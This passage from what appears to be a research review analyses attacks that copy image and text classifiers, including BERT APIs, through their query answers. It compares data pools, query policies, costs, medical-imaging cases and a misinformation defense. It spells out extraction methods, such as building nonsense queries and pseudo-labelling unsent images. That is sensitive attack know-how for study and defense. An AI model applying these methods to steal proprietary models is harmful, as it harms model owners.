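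When the attacker has relevant images and a small query budget, training on those images before sending any queries can provide nearly all of the gain. *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks* (Genç, 2024) applied contrastive learning to a pool of CIFAR-10 images and then trained the copy on the victim's hard labels. With 250 queries, the pre-trained copy reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training.

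Genç then let the copy label the unsent images. It used its own prediction where it was confident, and otherwise took the label of the most similar image that already had one. This raised accuracy by only one more point, to 86.0%. Better guesses might not have helped much. In a test with 4,000 queries, restricting the guesses to confident ones raised the share of correct labels from 92.8% to 98.3%, but the final copy improved by 0.3 points.

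Genç reports better results than MixMatch, measured by the gap in accuracy between copy and victim. When Genç also drew queries from the victim's training images, 250 queries produced a copy with 87.7% accuracy from a victim with 94.4%, while Jagielski and colleagues got 88.0% from a victim with 95.75%. On house numbers, Genç's copy reached 80.3% with 1,000 queries, far below the 96.9% that Jagielski and colleagues reported for MixMatch, though the two studies used different networks and images.

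### Separating the data from the policy

If most of a copy's accuracy comes from images the attacker already has, the victim's contribution is less clear. Shafran and colleagues argue that the victim often contributes only labels. They describe an attacker by the in-distribution data it holds, the other data it can use, and its policy for choosing queries from both. Published attacks tend to differ in all three, so a better result may come from better images even when researchers credit the policy.

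The baseline attacker has a random share of the victim's training set, sends all of it to the victim for soft labels, and makes no other queries. The attackers compared with it hold the same share but add other queries until the total equals the size of the full training set.

One victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the extra queries sent to it were noise, images of house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. The other was a BERT language model trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The extra queries sent to it were random letters, random sequences of real words or Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the baseline attacker's copies.

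| Share of the training set | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| None (the victim itself) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Extra queries helped mainly when the attacker had few in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, they improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. With 500 training images and 49,500 unrelated photographs of house numbers, the copy was 75.3% accurate, close to the 79.2% reached with 5,000 training images alone.

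The baseline attacker sends every image it has, so this design changes the number of images held and the number of queries together. The 79.21% for 10% of the data reflects both holding 5,000 images and making 5,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues separated the two by letting the attacker hold all 50,000 images but send only 4,000, and their copy reached 93.29%. A copy trained without the unsent images still reached 86.51% with 4,000 queries, so differences in training must also explain part of the gap between the studies.

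### A victim that misleads on unfamiliar inputs

To test how far unrelated queries depend on the victim treating unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones, Shafran and colleagues altered their victims to give false answers to inputs that looked out-of-distribution. For CIFAR-10, the altered victim handles each query in four steps:

1. The original network calculates its logits and divides them by 2 before applying softmax, which makes its probabilities less extreme.
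2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the attacker receives the original answer.
3. If not, a separate network turns the image into a list of features and finds the nearest of 50 reference points, five for each class.
4. Each reference point has a fixed false class assigned to it. The altered victim returns logits typical of that class.

Similar images tend to share a reference point and so get the same false class. The attacker therefore sees a plausible pattern, and the copy can waste capacity learning it. Shafran and colleagues confirmed that their copies learned some of the false pattern.

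Extra queries lost most of their value against the altered victims. The copies' accuracy fell toward that of the baseline attacker, and sometimes below it. Attackers who had few in-distribution images lost the most accuracy. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or sequences of real words, because the original network was often confident about those and the attacker still received its real predictions.

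The alteration also damaged the victims. The threshold in the table is the probability below which a query gets a false answer.

| Threshold | Genuine CIFAR-10 inputs given false answers | Victim's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Victim's accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% | 32.1% |

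No company could sell a classifier that had lost 35 points of accuracy, and Shafran and colleagues say that they built the altered victim to test their hypothesis, not as a proposed defense. The test shows that the value of unrelated queries depends on how the victim behaves outside its domain, but not that such queries fail against ordinary victims. In the experiments with Knockoff Nets and Copycat CNN, unrelated queries often succeeded.

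Even less weight should go to the paper's related estimate that a noise image has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR-10 distribution. Shafran and colleagues count an image as in-distribution if the victim's highest probability is above 90%. With ordinary softmax, 59% of noise images meet that threshold. They get 0.00001% only by dividing the logits by 2, which changes the victim's confidence but not how much the noise resembles a photograph.

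Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation defense works on a similar principle with less overhead. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested it on a classifier of gallbladder ultrasound images. The defense lowered the victim's accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%. The copy made with random queries fell from 75.4% to 62.3%, and the one made with entropy selection fell from 74.6% to 65.6%. But the copy made with k-center selection improved slightly, from 70.5% to 73.0%. An owner can therefore use the defense to make some queries less useful with little loss of accuracy, but can't rely on it against every attack.

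### Victim labels against true labels

Shafran and colleagues tested whether a copy learns anything from the victim beyond the right class. They trained copies on the same in-distribution inputs with either the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. The copies were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10, MNLI and the object, bird and indoor scene classification tasks from Knockoff Nets. With 30% of the training set, they also learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim is merely a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that somebody else could supply.

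Soft labels did help when data were scarce. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and noise for the remaining queries, the copy was 47.2% accurate with soft labels and 26.4% with hard ones. With 10% of the training set, the accuracies were 82.6% and 81.3%. An attacker with few relevant images therefore gets more than labels from the victim, since a noise image has no true label and the attacker must query the victim to learn how it classifies one.

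The main comparison is also biased toward the conclusion because the inputs came from the victim's own training set. The victim had already learned the true labels of those inputs, so its answers can add little to those labels. A fairer test would use new images, or a victim trained on data the attacker does not have.

Jagielski and colleagues came close to the latter with ImageNet. Their victim was trained on a billion other images, and copies trained on its labels were more accurate than copies trained on the true labels in every comparison. With a tenth of the images and the rotation task, the best copy's top-one accuracy was 64.5% with the victim's labels and 62.5% with the true ones. Without the rotation task, the victim's labels raised top-five accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Correia-Silva and colleagues had found a larger difference with hard labels, about 8 points when they trained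 copies of their object classifier on problem-domain images.

So the finding that a copy learns no more from the victim's labels than from true labels holds best when both models are trained on the same images. It is weaker when the victim has learned from much more data than the attacker has.

### What the labels are worth

Even a victim that supplies nothing but labels may be worth copying if its labels are cheap. Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of building a classifier with the cost of copying one. If a developer uses $n$ images and the attacker uses $n_a$, copying is cheaper when

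$$n_a(p_a + c_a) < n(p + c),$$

where $p$ and $p_a$ are the prices of one label for the developer and the attacker, and $c$ and $c_a$ are their costs of collecting one image. They leave out the cost of training.

For CIFAR-10, they treat images as free because anyone can gather pictures of cats and trucks from the web. They quote prices of \$2,000 from Google and \$2,400 (4 cents an image) from Amazon for having people label all 60,000 images. They say their calculation uses Google's price, but it uses Amazon's.

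| Attack | Break-even price per query, Amazon's \$2,400 | Break-even price per query, Google's \$2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million generated queries | \$0.00012 | \$0.00010 |
| 3,000 in-distribution queries | \$0.80 | \$0.67 |

The mix-up does not change the conclusion about generated queries. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that commercial image services charged \$1 to \$1.50 per thousand queries, so 20 million queries would have cost \$20,000 to \$30,000. That is at least eight times the price of labeling CIFAR-10 by hand, and the resulting classifier is less accurate.

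The calculation for 3,000 queries is less convincing. Shafran and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy matches the victim, but their baseline copy had only 79.2% accuracy with 5,000 queries. The \$0.80 figure is therefore based on comparing the cost of a good classifier with that of a much worse one.

A more useful comparison is the price of the same 3,000 labels, which would be \$3 to \$4.50 from the victim and \$120 from human labelers at Amazon's price. Copying thus cuts the labeling bill by more than 96%, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that crowdsourcing may be just as cost-effective. But it saves less than \$120, which gives an attacker little reason to steal a model.

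Semi-supervised learning makes the saving from taking a victim's labels even smaller, because an attacker that makes better use of unlabeled images needs fewer labels. MixMatch reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, which people would supply for \$10.

The attacker's saving also depends on the cost of the images. If both sides need the same number of images and pay the same amount $c$ to collect each one, the attacker saves the fraction $(p - p_a)/(p + c)$ of the total. With queries at \$0.0012, labels at 4 cents and free images, the saving is 97%. If each image instead costs \$1 to collect, the saving falls below 4%. If each image costs \$1 and each label costs \$6, it is about 86%. Copying a model to save on labels therefore makes most sense when images are cheap to collect and labels are expensive.

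### Medical images

Medical labels are the usual example of expensive labels, and Shafran and colleagues accept that querying a victim model may be the cheapest way to get them. Zhao and colleagues cite a labeling company that charged \$6 per image, so 5,000 labels would cost \$30,000. The same number of queries would cost \$600 if a medical service charged 12 cents per query, a hundred times the price of an ordinary image service.

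Raj and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the gallbladder classifier, which returned hard labels and was 90.2% accurate. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 ultrasound videos in a different public collection and sent 5,000 of them to the classifier. In their method, QueryWise, the attacker first trains a network on the classifier's answers. That network then predicts soft labels for the unsent frames, and the attacker trains the final copy on all the frames, using only predictions with more than 95% confidence. A second network, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the copy's, helps keep the predictions stable.

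The table gives results for copies with the same 50-layer design. FixMatch is another common semi-supervised method.

| Queries and use of unsent frames | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, none | 66.4% | 71.3% |
| Random, FixMatch | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Random, QueryWise | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| k-center, none | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| k-center, QueryWise | 73.0% | 80.3% |

QueryWise improved on the random copy by 5 points, but the percentages suggest a test set of 122 images, so the gain would be only six images. On a lung ultrasound classifier for COVID-19 with 89.9% accuracy, QueryWise raised the copy's fidelity from 70.6% to 71.2% but lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 63.9%. Images not sent to the victim helped less reliably here than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where they came from the victim's own training set.

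The best gallbladder copy, which had a different design, reached 77% accuracy. That is 13 points below the victim, but Raj and colleagues cite two radiologists who scored 70.0% and 68.3% on the same task. Hiring them could cost an attacker far more than querying the victim, and their labels would be less accurate. This is the best argument against treating the victim as just another labeling service, though nobody measured how accurate the victim's labels were on the attacker's video frames.

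A chest X-ray experiment by Genç also looks promising for attackers but is less realistic. With 600 queries and 4,616 unsent images, the copy's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.8% after it labeled the unsent images itself. However, Genç chose 300 images with pneumonia and 300 without for the queries, which an attacker with no labels could not do.

### Does the data matter more than the policy?

Shafran and colleagues say that in-distribution data outweigh other factors, including the policy for choosing queries. Their experiments support the claim about data much better than the claim about policy. They compared many kinds of query, but the only learned policy they tested for choosing among real images was their version of the one from Knockoff Nets. They did not test entropy, k-center or any other active-learning rule.

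Other experiments suggest that a good selection policy adds relatively little. K-center added an average of about 2 points in ActiveThief, and the selection rule in SwiftThief added a little over 1. Changing the data, for example from noise to photographs, can make a difference of tens of points.

A bad policy for selecting queries can lower the copy's accuracy much more than a good one raises it. Raj and colleagues copied several classifiers of ordinary photographs with 5,000 hard-label queries each. On CIFAR-10, random queries gave 65.9% accuracy, k-center gave 68.0% and entropy gave 47.5%. On house numbers, random queries gave 67.5%, k-center 72.8% and entropy 41.0%. On indoor scenes, k-center beat random queries by 7 points. Training on the unsent images as well raised the accuracy of the random-query copy on CIFAR-10 to 73.1%, a larger gain than k-center selection gave.

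The strongest argument for Shafran and colleagues' position is that a policy can only choose from the images the attacker has. If the pool contains no good picture of a rare bird, no policy can find one. An attacker with plenty of relevant images may do nearly as well by picking them at random. If people can also label those images cheaply, the attacker does not need to query the victim model.

The strongest reply is that attackers cannot always get better data. A company that has already gathered every scan it can find can improve its copy only by choosing better queries, training on the scans it has not sent as queries, or buying more answers, even if a different pool would have mattered more.

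## A 2025 test of data source and query selection under fixed budgets

To separate the effect of the pool from that of the policy, an experiment has to vary each while keeping the victim, the budget and the form of the answer the same. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 classifiers that return only hard labels. They trained three victims, a SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters and 91.76% accuracy and two ResNet-34s with about 21 million parameters each. One ResNet-34 was trained from scratch (93.61% accuracy) and the other was pre-trained on ImageNet (97.14%).

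The attacks varied in four ways:

- The pool was CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes) or a set of images from the generator Stable Diffusion.
- The budget was 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000 queries.
- The policy was random sampling, active learning, adversarial augmentation, or active learning and adversarial augmentation together.
- The copy was a SimpleNet trained from scratch, or a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet.

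This gives 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 180 configurations for each victim. Every pool had 45,000 images for queries and another 5,000 for checking the copy. The final scores come from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Three pools under random sampling

The table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, using random sampling.

| Pool | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
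|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.50% | 88.54% | 91.01% | 92.40% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49% | 82.24% | 84.69% | 87.52% | 89.64% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.32% | 69.52% | 73.40% | 76.19% | 77.28% |

The pools ranked in the same order for all three victims at all five budgets. A thousand CIFAR-10 images gave a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. Larger budgets narrowed the gap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 from 11 points to less than 4, but the gap between CIFAR-10 and the generated images was still 16 points at 45,000 queries.

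The CIFAR-10 row describes an unusually lucky attacker, whose pool is the same collection that trained the victims. The CINIC-10 row is meant to show how well photographs from the problem domain work, but 22% of CINIC-10 comes from CIFAR-10. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built it by adding 210,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, as described in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*. *Attackers Can Do Better* does not mention removing the CIFAR-10 images.

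If those images stayed in, 10,000 random queries from CINIC-10 would include about 2,200 CIFAR-10 images. In the top row, 1,000 such images give 82.50% fidelity and 5,000 give 88.54%, so 2,200 alone could produce the 84.69% in the middle row. With 45,000 queries, the overlap would be about 10,000 images, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images alone gave a better copy than the whole CINIC-10 pool. The experiment may therefore overstate how well an attacker can do with photographs from another source.

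The generated pool has little variety. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote short prompts for each class and listed things to avoid, such as "cropped" and "two heads". The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and color, so they named 31 kinds of bird instead. But cats, dogs, deer and trucks had only one prompt each.

The choice of copy model also made a large difference. With 10,000 random queries to the same victim, a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch reached 81.05% fidelity using CIFAR-10 images, 71.91% using CINIC-10 and 43.49% using generated images. The pre-trained ResNet-18 did 10, 13 and 30 points better, respectively. The two copies also differ in design, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference. Still, ImageNet has many pictures of animals and vehicles, so a copy that starts from ImageNet weights depends less on its queries. Switching from CIFAR-10 to generated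 images lowered fidelity by almost 38 points for SimpleNet and by 18 for ResNet-18.

### Why a simple pool flatters the copy

An attacker who has no CIFAR-10 images cannot test the copy on them, but can instead hold back part of the pool and measure fidelity there. The 5,000 extra images were for this purpose. The table compares this estimate with the actual fidelity on CIFAR-10 for the same victim and ResNet-18 copy.

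| Pool and budget | Fidelity on held-back pool images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 1,000 | 91.22% | 66.32% |
| Stable Diffusion, 45,000 | 92.94% | 77.28% |
| CINIC-10, 1,000 | 67.70% | 71.49% |
| CINIC-10, 45,000 | 77.88% | 89.64% |

Testing on generated images makes the copy look up to 25 points better than it is. If most of the cat pictures in a pool look alike, a copy can agree with the victim on nearly all of them after learning a few obvious features. The pictures held back for testing come from the same prompts as the training pictures, so they don't include the awkward poses and cluttered backgrounds on which the copy fails.

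Between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, the attacker's own estimate of fidelity rises by less than 2 points, while real fidelity rises by 11, so an attacker who relies on the estimate could stop too early. The estimate is also a poor guide for choosing training settings, which is what Oliynyk and colleagues used it for.

CINIC-10 has the opposite effect. Darlow and colleagues note that its ImageNet pictures are noisier than CIFAR-10's and less often centered on the object, and that its deer class includes some cows and goats. A copy that agrees with the victim on 78% of such pictures does much better on CIFAR-10 images.

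Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should prefer a pool more complex than the victim's training data to a simpler one. The advice is reasonable, but they base it on only one pool of each kind. The more complex pool also consisted of real photographs and may have included the victim's training images, so something other than complexity may have made it better.

### What the policies added

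The active learning policy is ActiveThief's combination of DeepFool and k-center, with two changes to save computing time. The DeepFool shortlist is only twice the size of each batch, and the attacker selects from a different part of the pool in each round.

In adversarial augmentation, the attacker picks images at random, makes a DeepFool version of each, and sends both to the victim. The combined policy picks the source images by active learning instead. After the initial seed, both policies use half of their queries on altered images, so the attacker sends fewer different photographs for the same budget.

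The detailed results are for a ResNet-18 copy and the generated pool. The table gives the change in fidelity compared with random sampling, in percentage points.

| Victim | Policy | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | Active learning | −1.77 | −0.16 | +3.28 | +1.23 | same queries |
| SimpleNet | Adversarial | −2.83 | −3.02 | −3.79 | −1.16 | −1.05 |
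| SimpleNet | Both | −2.83 | −2.82 | +0.85 | −1.80 | +0.38 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | Active learning | +1.92 | +3.14 | +5.15 | +2.60 | same queries |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | Adversarial | −0.49 | +0.94 | +2.84 | +0.29 | +0.90 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | Both | −0.88 | +4.68 | +2.32 | +1.69 | +0.30 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | Active learning | +1.08 | −2.15 | +4.98 | +4.46 | same queries |
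| ResNet-34, pre-trained | Adversarial | −2.32 | −3.22 | −0.19 | +2.98 | +0.54 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | Both | −2.61 | −2.69 | +4.23 | +5.58 | +1.71 |

Active learning helped in all six cases with 10,000 or 20,000 queries but hurt in three of the six with 1,000 or 5,000. Its average gain over the twelve cases was 2.0 points, close to the 1.8-point gain from the same pair of rules on images in ActiveThief.

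Adversarial augmentation lowered fidelity in nine of fifteen cases, including all five against SimpleNet. This is likely because DeepFool makes the smallest change that alters the copy's answer, so the victim will often give the altered image the same label as the original. The attacker has then used a second query on nearly the same image. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's changes are also too small to make adversarial examples that transfer, since at most 16% of the examples built on their copies fooled the victim.

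They attribute the poor results at small budgets to the seed, which may be too small for the copy to rank images well. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) gives a similar reason for the failures of ordinary active learning with few labels. This does not explain every case, because active learning gained 1 to 2 points on both ResNet-34s with only 1,000 queries.

### The policy gain beside the pool gap

For the other two pools, Oliynyk and colleagues report optimized scores without saying which policy produced them. These appear to be the best scores among the three policies, so they probably overstate what an attacker would get by choosing one policy in advance. The next table uses these scores for 10,000 queries to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, again with a ResNet-18 copy.

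| Pool | Random sampling | Best policy | Gain from the policy | Gain from random sampling in the next better pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 73.40% | 78.55% | 5.15 points | 11.29 points |
| CINIC-10 | 84.69% | 85.95% | 1.26 points | 6.32 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.01% | 91.93% | 0.92 points | none better |

Changing the data pool had more than twice the effect of changing the query selection policy, even for generated images, where the policy helped most. Random queries from a better pool also beat queries chosen by the best policy from a worse pool at every budget in the study.

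Selection probably helps more with generated images because so many of them are alike. A random draw wastes queries on near-duplicates, which k-center is designed to avoid. In a varied pool such as CIFAR-10, most images help train the copy, so selection has less to improve. If this is right, a 5-point gain on generated images is a poor guide to how much selection would help an attacker with good photographs.

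### Why selection fades as the budget approaches the pool

Active learning has no result at 45,000 queries because, at that budget, every policy that only picks images from the pool ends up sending all of them. The attacker then trains the final copy from scratch on the same images and labels, so the order of the queries makes no difference and the copies can differ only through chance variation in training.

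The effect sets in well before the pool runs out. Let the pool hold $N$ images and the budget be $B$. Whatever set of $B$ images a policy chooses, a random draw of the same size will include, on average, a share

$$\frac{B}{N}$$

of them. With 45,000 images in the pool, a random draw shares about 2% of its images with the chosen set at 1,000 queries, 22% at 10,000 and 44% at 20,000.

DeepFool also has less influence at larger budgets in this version of active learning. If the attacker divides the pool equally among the rounds and the total budget is 20,000, a shortlist twice the size of each batch covers nearly 90% of the available images. DeepFool therefore excludes few images, and k-center makes almost the whole selection.

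Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, use the same reasoning to measure active learning. They assume that all selection rules perform equally before selection begins and again once every item in the pool has a label, so any advantage must start and end at zero. They found 306 papers that test selection rules. Of these, 169 compare results at one final budget, and which rule looks better can depend on where the experiment stopped.

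Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that selection is most useful for mid-range budgets, starting from 10,000 queries. The upper end of that range depends on the size of the attacker's image pool. An attacker with a million images would still have plenty to choose from after 45,000 queries, and one using Stable Diffusion can keep generating more. Budgets are therefore easier to compare across studies as a share of the pool than as a number of queries.

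The argument does not apply to adversarial augmentation, which creates new images. At 45,000 queries, augmentation still changed fidelity by −1.05 to +0.90 points, because the attacker had replaced some of the pool's images with altered versions of others.

Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 generated images chosen by active learning gave 78.55% fidelity, while all 45,000 gave 77.28%, which does not fit the expected curve. A varied selection may be better than the whole pool, because thousands of near-identical images may push the copy toward features that matter only in generated images. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

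### How the victim's accuracy limits fidelity

A copy finds it much easier to match a victim's correct answers than its mistakes. Let $a$ be the victim's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the copy matches, and $m$ the share of its mistakes that the copy repeats. Then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m .$$

Oliynyk and colleagues measured these shares after 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, using copies with the same design as their victims.

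| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Correct answers matched | Mistakes repeated | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, matching correct answers contributes 92.15 points of fidelity and repeated mistakes only 1.35. A victim that makes fewer mistakes has less behavior that is hard to copy. Correct answers are easier to copy because any good network can learn to recognize the true class, while a mistake on a particular photograph may depend on accidents of the victim's training. Similarly, Jagielski and colleagues found that copies of a clothing classifier agreed most easily on the images most typical of their class.

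The attacker's CIFAR-10 pool adds to the difficulty in this experiment because it consists of the victim's own training images. A network makes few mistakes on images it was trained on, so the pool's labels contain few of the errors that the copy would have to learn. This would also explain how a ResNet-34 copy reached 96.67% accuracy when its victim had 93.61%, since the copy started from ImageNet weights and trained on labels that were nearly all correct.

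Oliynyk and colleagues say that fidelity does not exceed the victim's accuracy, but the formula sets no such ceiling. Fidelity is higher than accuracy whenever

$$(1-a)\,m > a\,(1-c),$$

that is, when the copy repeats more mistakes than it misses correct answers. One of their own results crosses the line by a small margin, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet with 91.95% fidelity to a victim that is 91.76% accurate. Jagielski and colleagues had already found 93.4% agreement with a victim that was about 90% accurate.

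*On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* (Pape, Däubener and colleagues, 2023) reports larger differences. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 victims on half of the training images and queried them with the other half, so the answers should have included more of the victims' mistakes. For a victim with 83.6% accuracy, a group of six networks reached 86.96% fidelity and a single network reached 85.18%. For a victim with 93.7% accuracy, the best copy reached 94.09% fidelity, but that difference is too small to be meaningful because they measured accuracy and fidelity on different halves of the test set.

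High accuracy makes a victim easier to copy only when the attacker's data are good enough. With 45,000 random generated images, the ResNet-18 copy had 78.78% fidelity to SimpleNet, the least accurate victim, and 74.00% to the pre-trained ResNet-34, the most accurate. At these fidelity levels, most disagreements between copy and victim come from the copy's errors on real photographs.

### What a fair comparison requires

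A fair test of a policy compares two attackers who differ in nothing else. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, set the same standard for their field, where the right baseline is the same attacker without the explanation. For a policy $\pi$, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = F(\pi, D, C, B) - F(\text{random}, D, C, B),$$

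where $F$ is fidelity, $D$ the pool, $C$ the copy's design and starting weights, and $B$ the budget, all for one victim and one form of answer. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) warns that an attack on a language model may look stronger only because its authors used another model, dataset or budget.

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues turn this principle into rules for copying image classifiers. They sort attacks by four kinds of data, three forms of answer, and whether the victim and copy share a design, which gives 24 categories. They consider a comparison fair only within a category. A quarter of the categories contain no papers at all, and the largest contains at most 11 of the 47 papers they reviewed. Their other recommendations include the following:

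- Report both accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy, and leave any standard test set unchanged.
- Count the queries used to check the copy as part of the budget.
- Compare every optimized attack with the same attack without the optimization.
- Check whether the attacker's data overlap with the victim's.
- State which models were pre-trained and on what data. Only 18 of the 47 papers do this for the copy and 7 for the victim.

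*Attackers Can Do Better* follows most of these rules, and the tables above rely on its random baselines. Besides the unexplained overlap in CINIC-10, it falls short on two of them. The budgets leave out the 5,000 checking images, although the attacker needs the victim's labels for these images to measure fidelity. An attack with a stated budget of 1,000 could therefore use 6,000 queries. Trying different seed sizes and numbers of rounds for active learning would take a real attacker still more queries.

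The paper also compares its attack using generated images with earlier data-free attacks. With 45,000 hard-label queries, the attack produced a copy that was 78.5% accurate, about the same as a copy Beetham and colleagues made with 20 million queries. Much of this reduction in queries comes from knowledge already stored in Stable Diffusion and in ImageNet weights.

*Attackers Can Do Better* neither recommends repeated runs nor uses them in its experiments. It reports each result as a single figure without error bars, and some of the figures look unstable. For the pre-trained ResNet-34, random sampling from the generated pool gave 72.14% fidelity with 5,000 queries but 69.16% with 20,000. Active learning's gain of 4.46 points at 20,000 queries is measured against the lower figure, and would be 1.48 points if measured against the 5,000-query result.

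Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) show in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* that results from a few runs can be misleading. They ran margin selection 100 times on a small dataset, where it beat random sampling on average, then drew small groups of those runs to imitate published studies. In some groups of three or five runs, margin selection did worse than random sampling. They settled on 50 runs for every experiment. Given this variability, the gap of 11 to 18 points between generated images and the other two pools is probably not due to chance, since it recurs with every victim, but most of the differences between policies could be.

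The study also covers only one task, sorting images into ten classes of common animals and vehicles. ImageNet and Stable Diffusion both represent these classes well, so the results can't show how the pools would compare for medical scans. The study doesn't compare these pools with unrelated photographs at the same budget, though Oliynyk and colleagues criticize earlier work for omitting that comparison.

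Small budgets may deserve the most attention in later tests. *I Stolenly Swear* cites a survey in which most deployed models allowed outsiders no queries. Unlimited queries were the next most common answer, but some models allowed fewer than 1,000 or fewer than 100. At 1,000 queries, the best selection policy gained less than 2 points on any of the three pools for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, while CIFAR-10 images beat generated ones by 16 points.

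## Copying language models: nonsense text, ordinary prompts and targeted prompts

Methods that build image queries by following a gradient do not carry over easily to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried a version that swaps words, with limited success. They then found that random strings of words could be enough to copy a language model.

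The victim models were versions of BERT, a public network that Google had trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. A developer adapts BERT to a task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network on labeled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The attacker had none of the victim's labeled examples and instead fine-tuned the same public BERT on the victim's answers.

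They copied victims for four tasks:

- SST2: judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MNLI: judge how one sentence relates to another, the task that Shafran and colleagues also used.
- SQuAD: pick out the words in a paragraph that answer a question.
- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

### Building a nonsense query

An MNLI query has two parts, a premise and a hypothesis.

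1. The attacker draws words at random from a list of words used in Wikipedia. One premise made this way was "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come".
2. The attacker swaps three of the words for other random words. The hypothesis became "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come".
3. The attacker sends both to the victim, which in this case answered "contradiction" with a probability of 99.89%.

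The second step imitates real MNLI examples, where the hypothesis often repeats much of the premise. For SQuAD, the attacker makes a question by drawing words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. Krishna and colleagues found that random words without such rules were not enough for tasks whose inputs have two related parts.

These queries are the text equivalent of noise. For comparison, Krishna and colleagues applied the same rules to real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. The table gives the copies' accuracy, or for SQuAD the F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The "original" rows are for BERT trained on the victim's training data with true labels, so the figure for the full set is the victim's score.

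| Task (size of victim's training set) | Training data | A tenth of that size | Same size | Ten times that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (67,349) | Original | 90.4% | 93.1% | none |
| | Nonsense | 75.9% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| | Wikipedia | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI (392,702) | Original | 81.9% | 85.8% | none |
| | Nonsense | 59.1% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| | Wikipedia | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| SQuAD (87,599) | Original | 84.1 | 90.6 | none |
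| | Nonsense | 60.6 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| | Wikipedia | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| BoolQ (9,427) | Original | 63.3% | 76.1% | none |
| | Wikipedia | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

With as many queries as the victim had training examples, nonsense text produced copies with 87% to 97% of the victim's score on the first three tasks. Wikipedia text did better in every comparison, especially with few queries. On SST2, its advantage was 14 points with 6,700 queries and 1 point with 670,000.

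Relevant data did better still on MNLI, where about 39,000 original examples gave 81.9% accuracy and 3.9 million Wikipedia queries gave 79.3%. The original examples had true labels, which may have helped. Shafran and colleagues used a tenth of the same set with labels from a slightly weaker victim, and their copy was about 4 points less accurate.

Hard labels lowered the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies by less than a percentage point on SST2, MNLI and BoolQ. Atli and colleagues found a far larger drop on CIFAR-10, but these text tasks have only two or three classes.

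### Why nonsense worked, and where it failed

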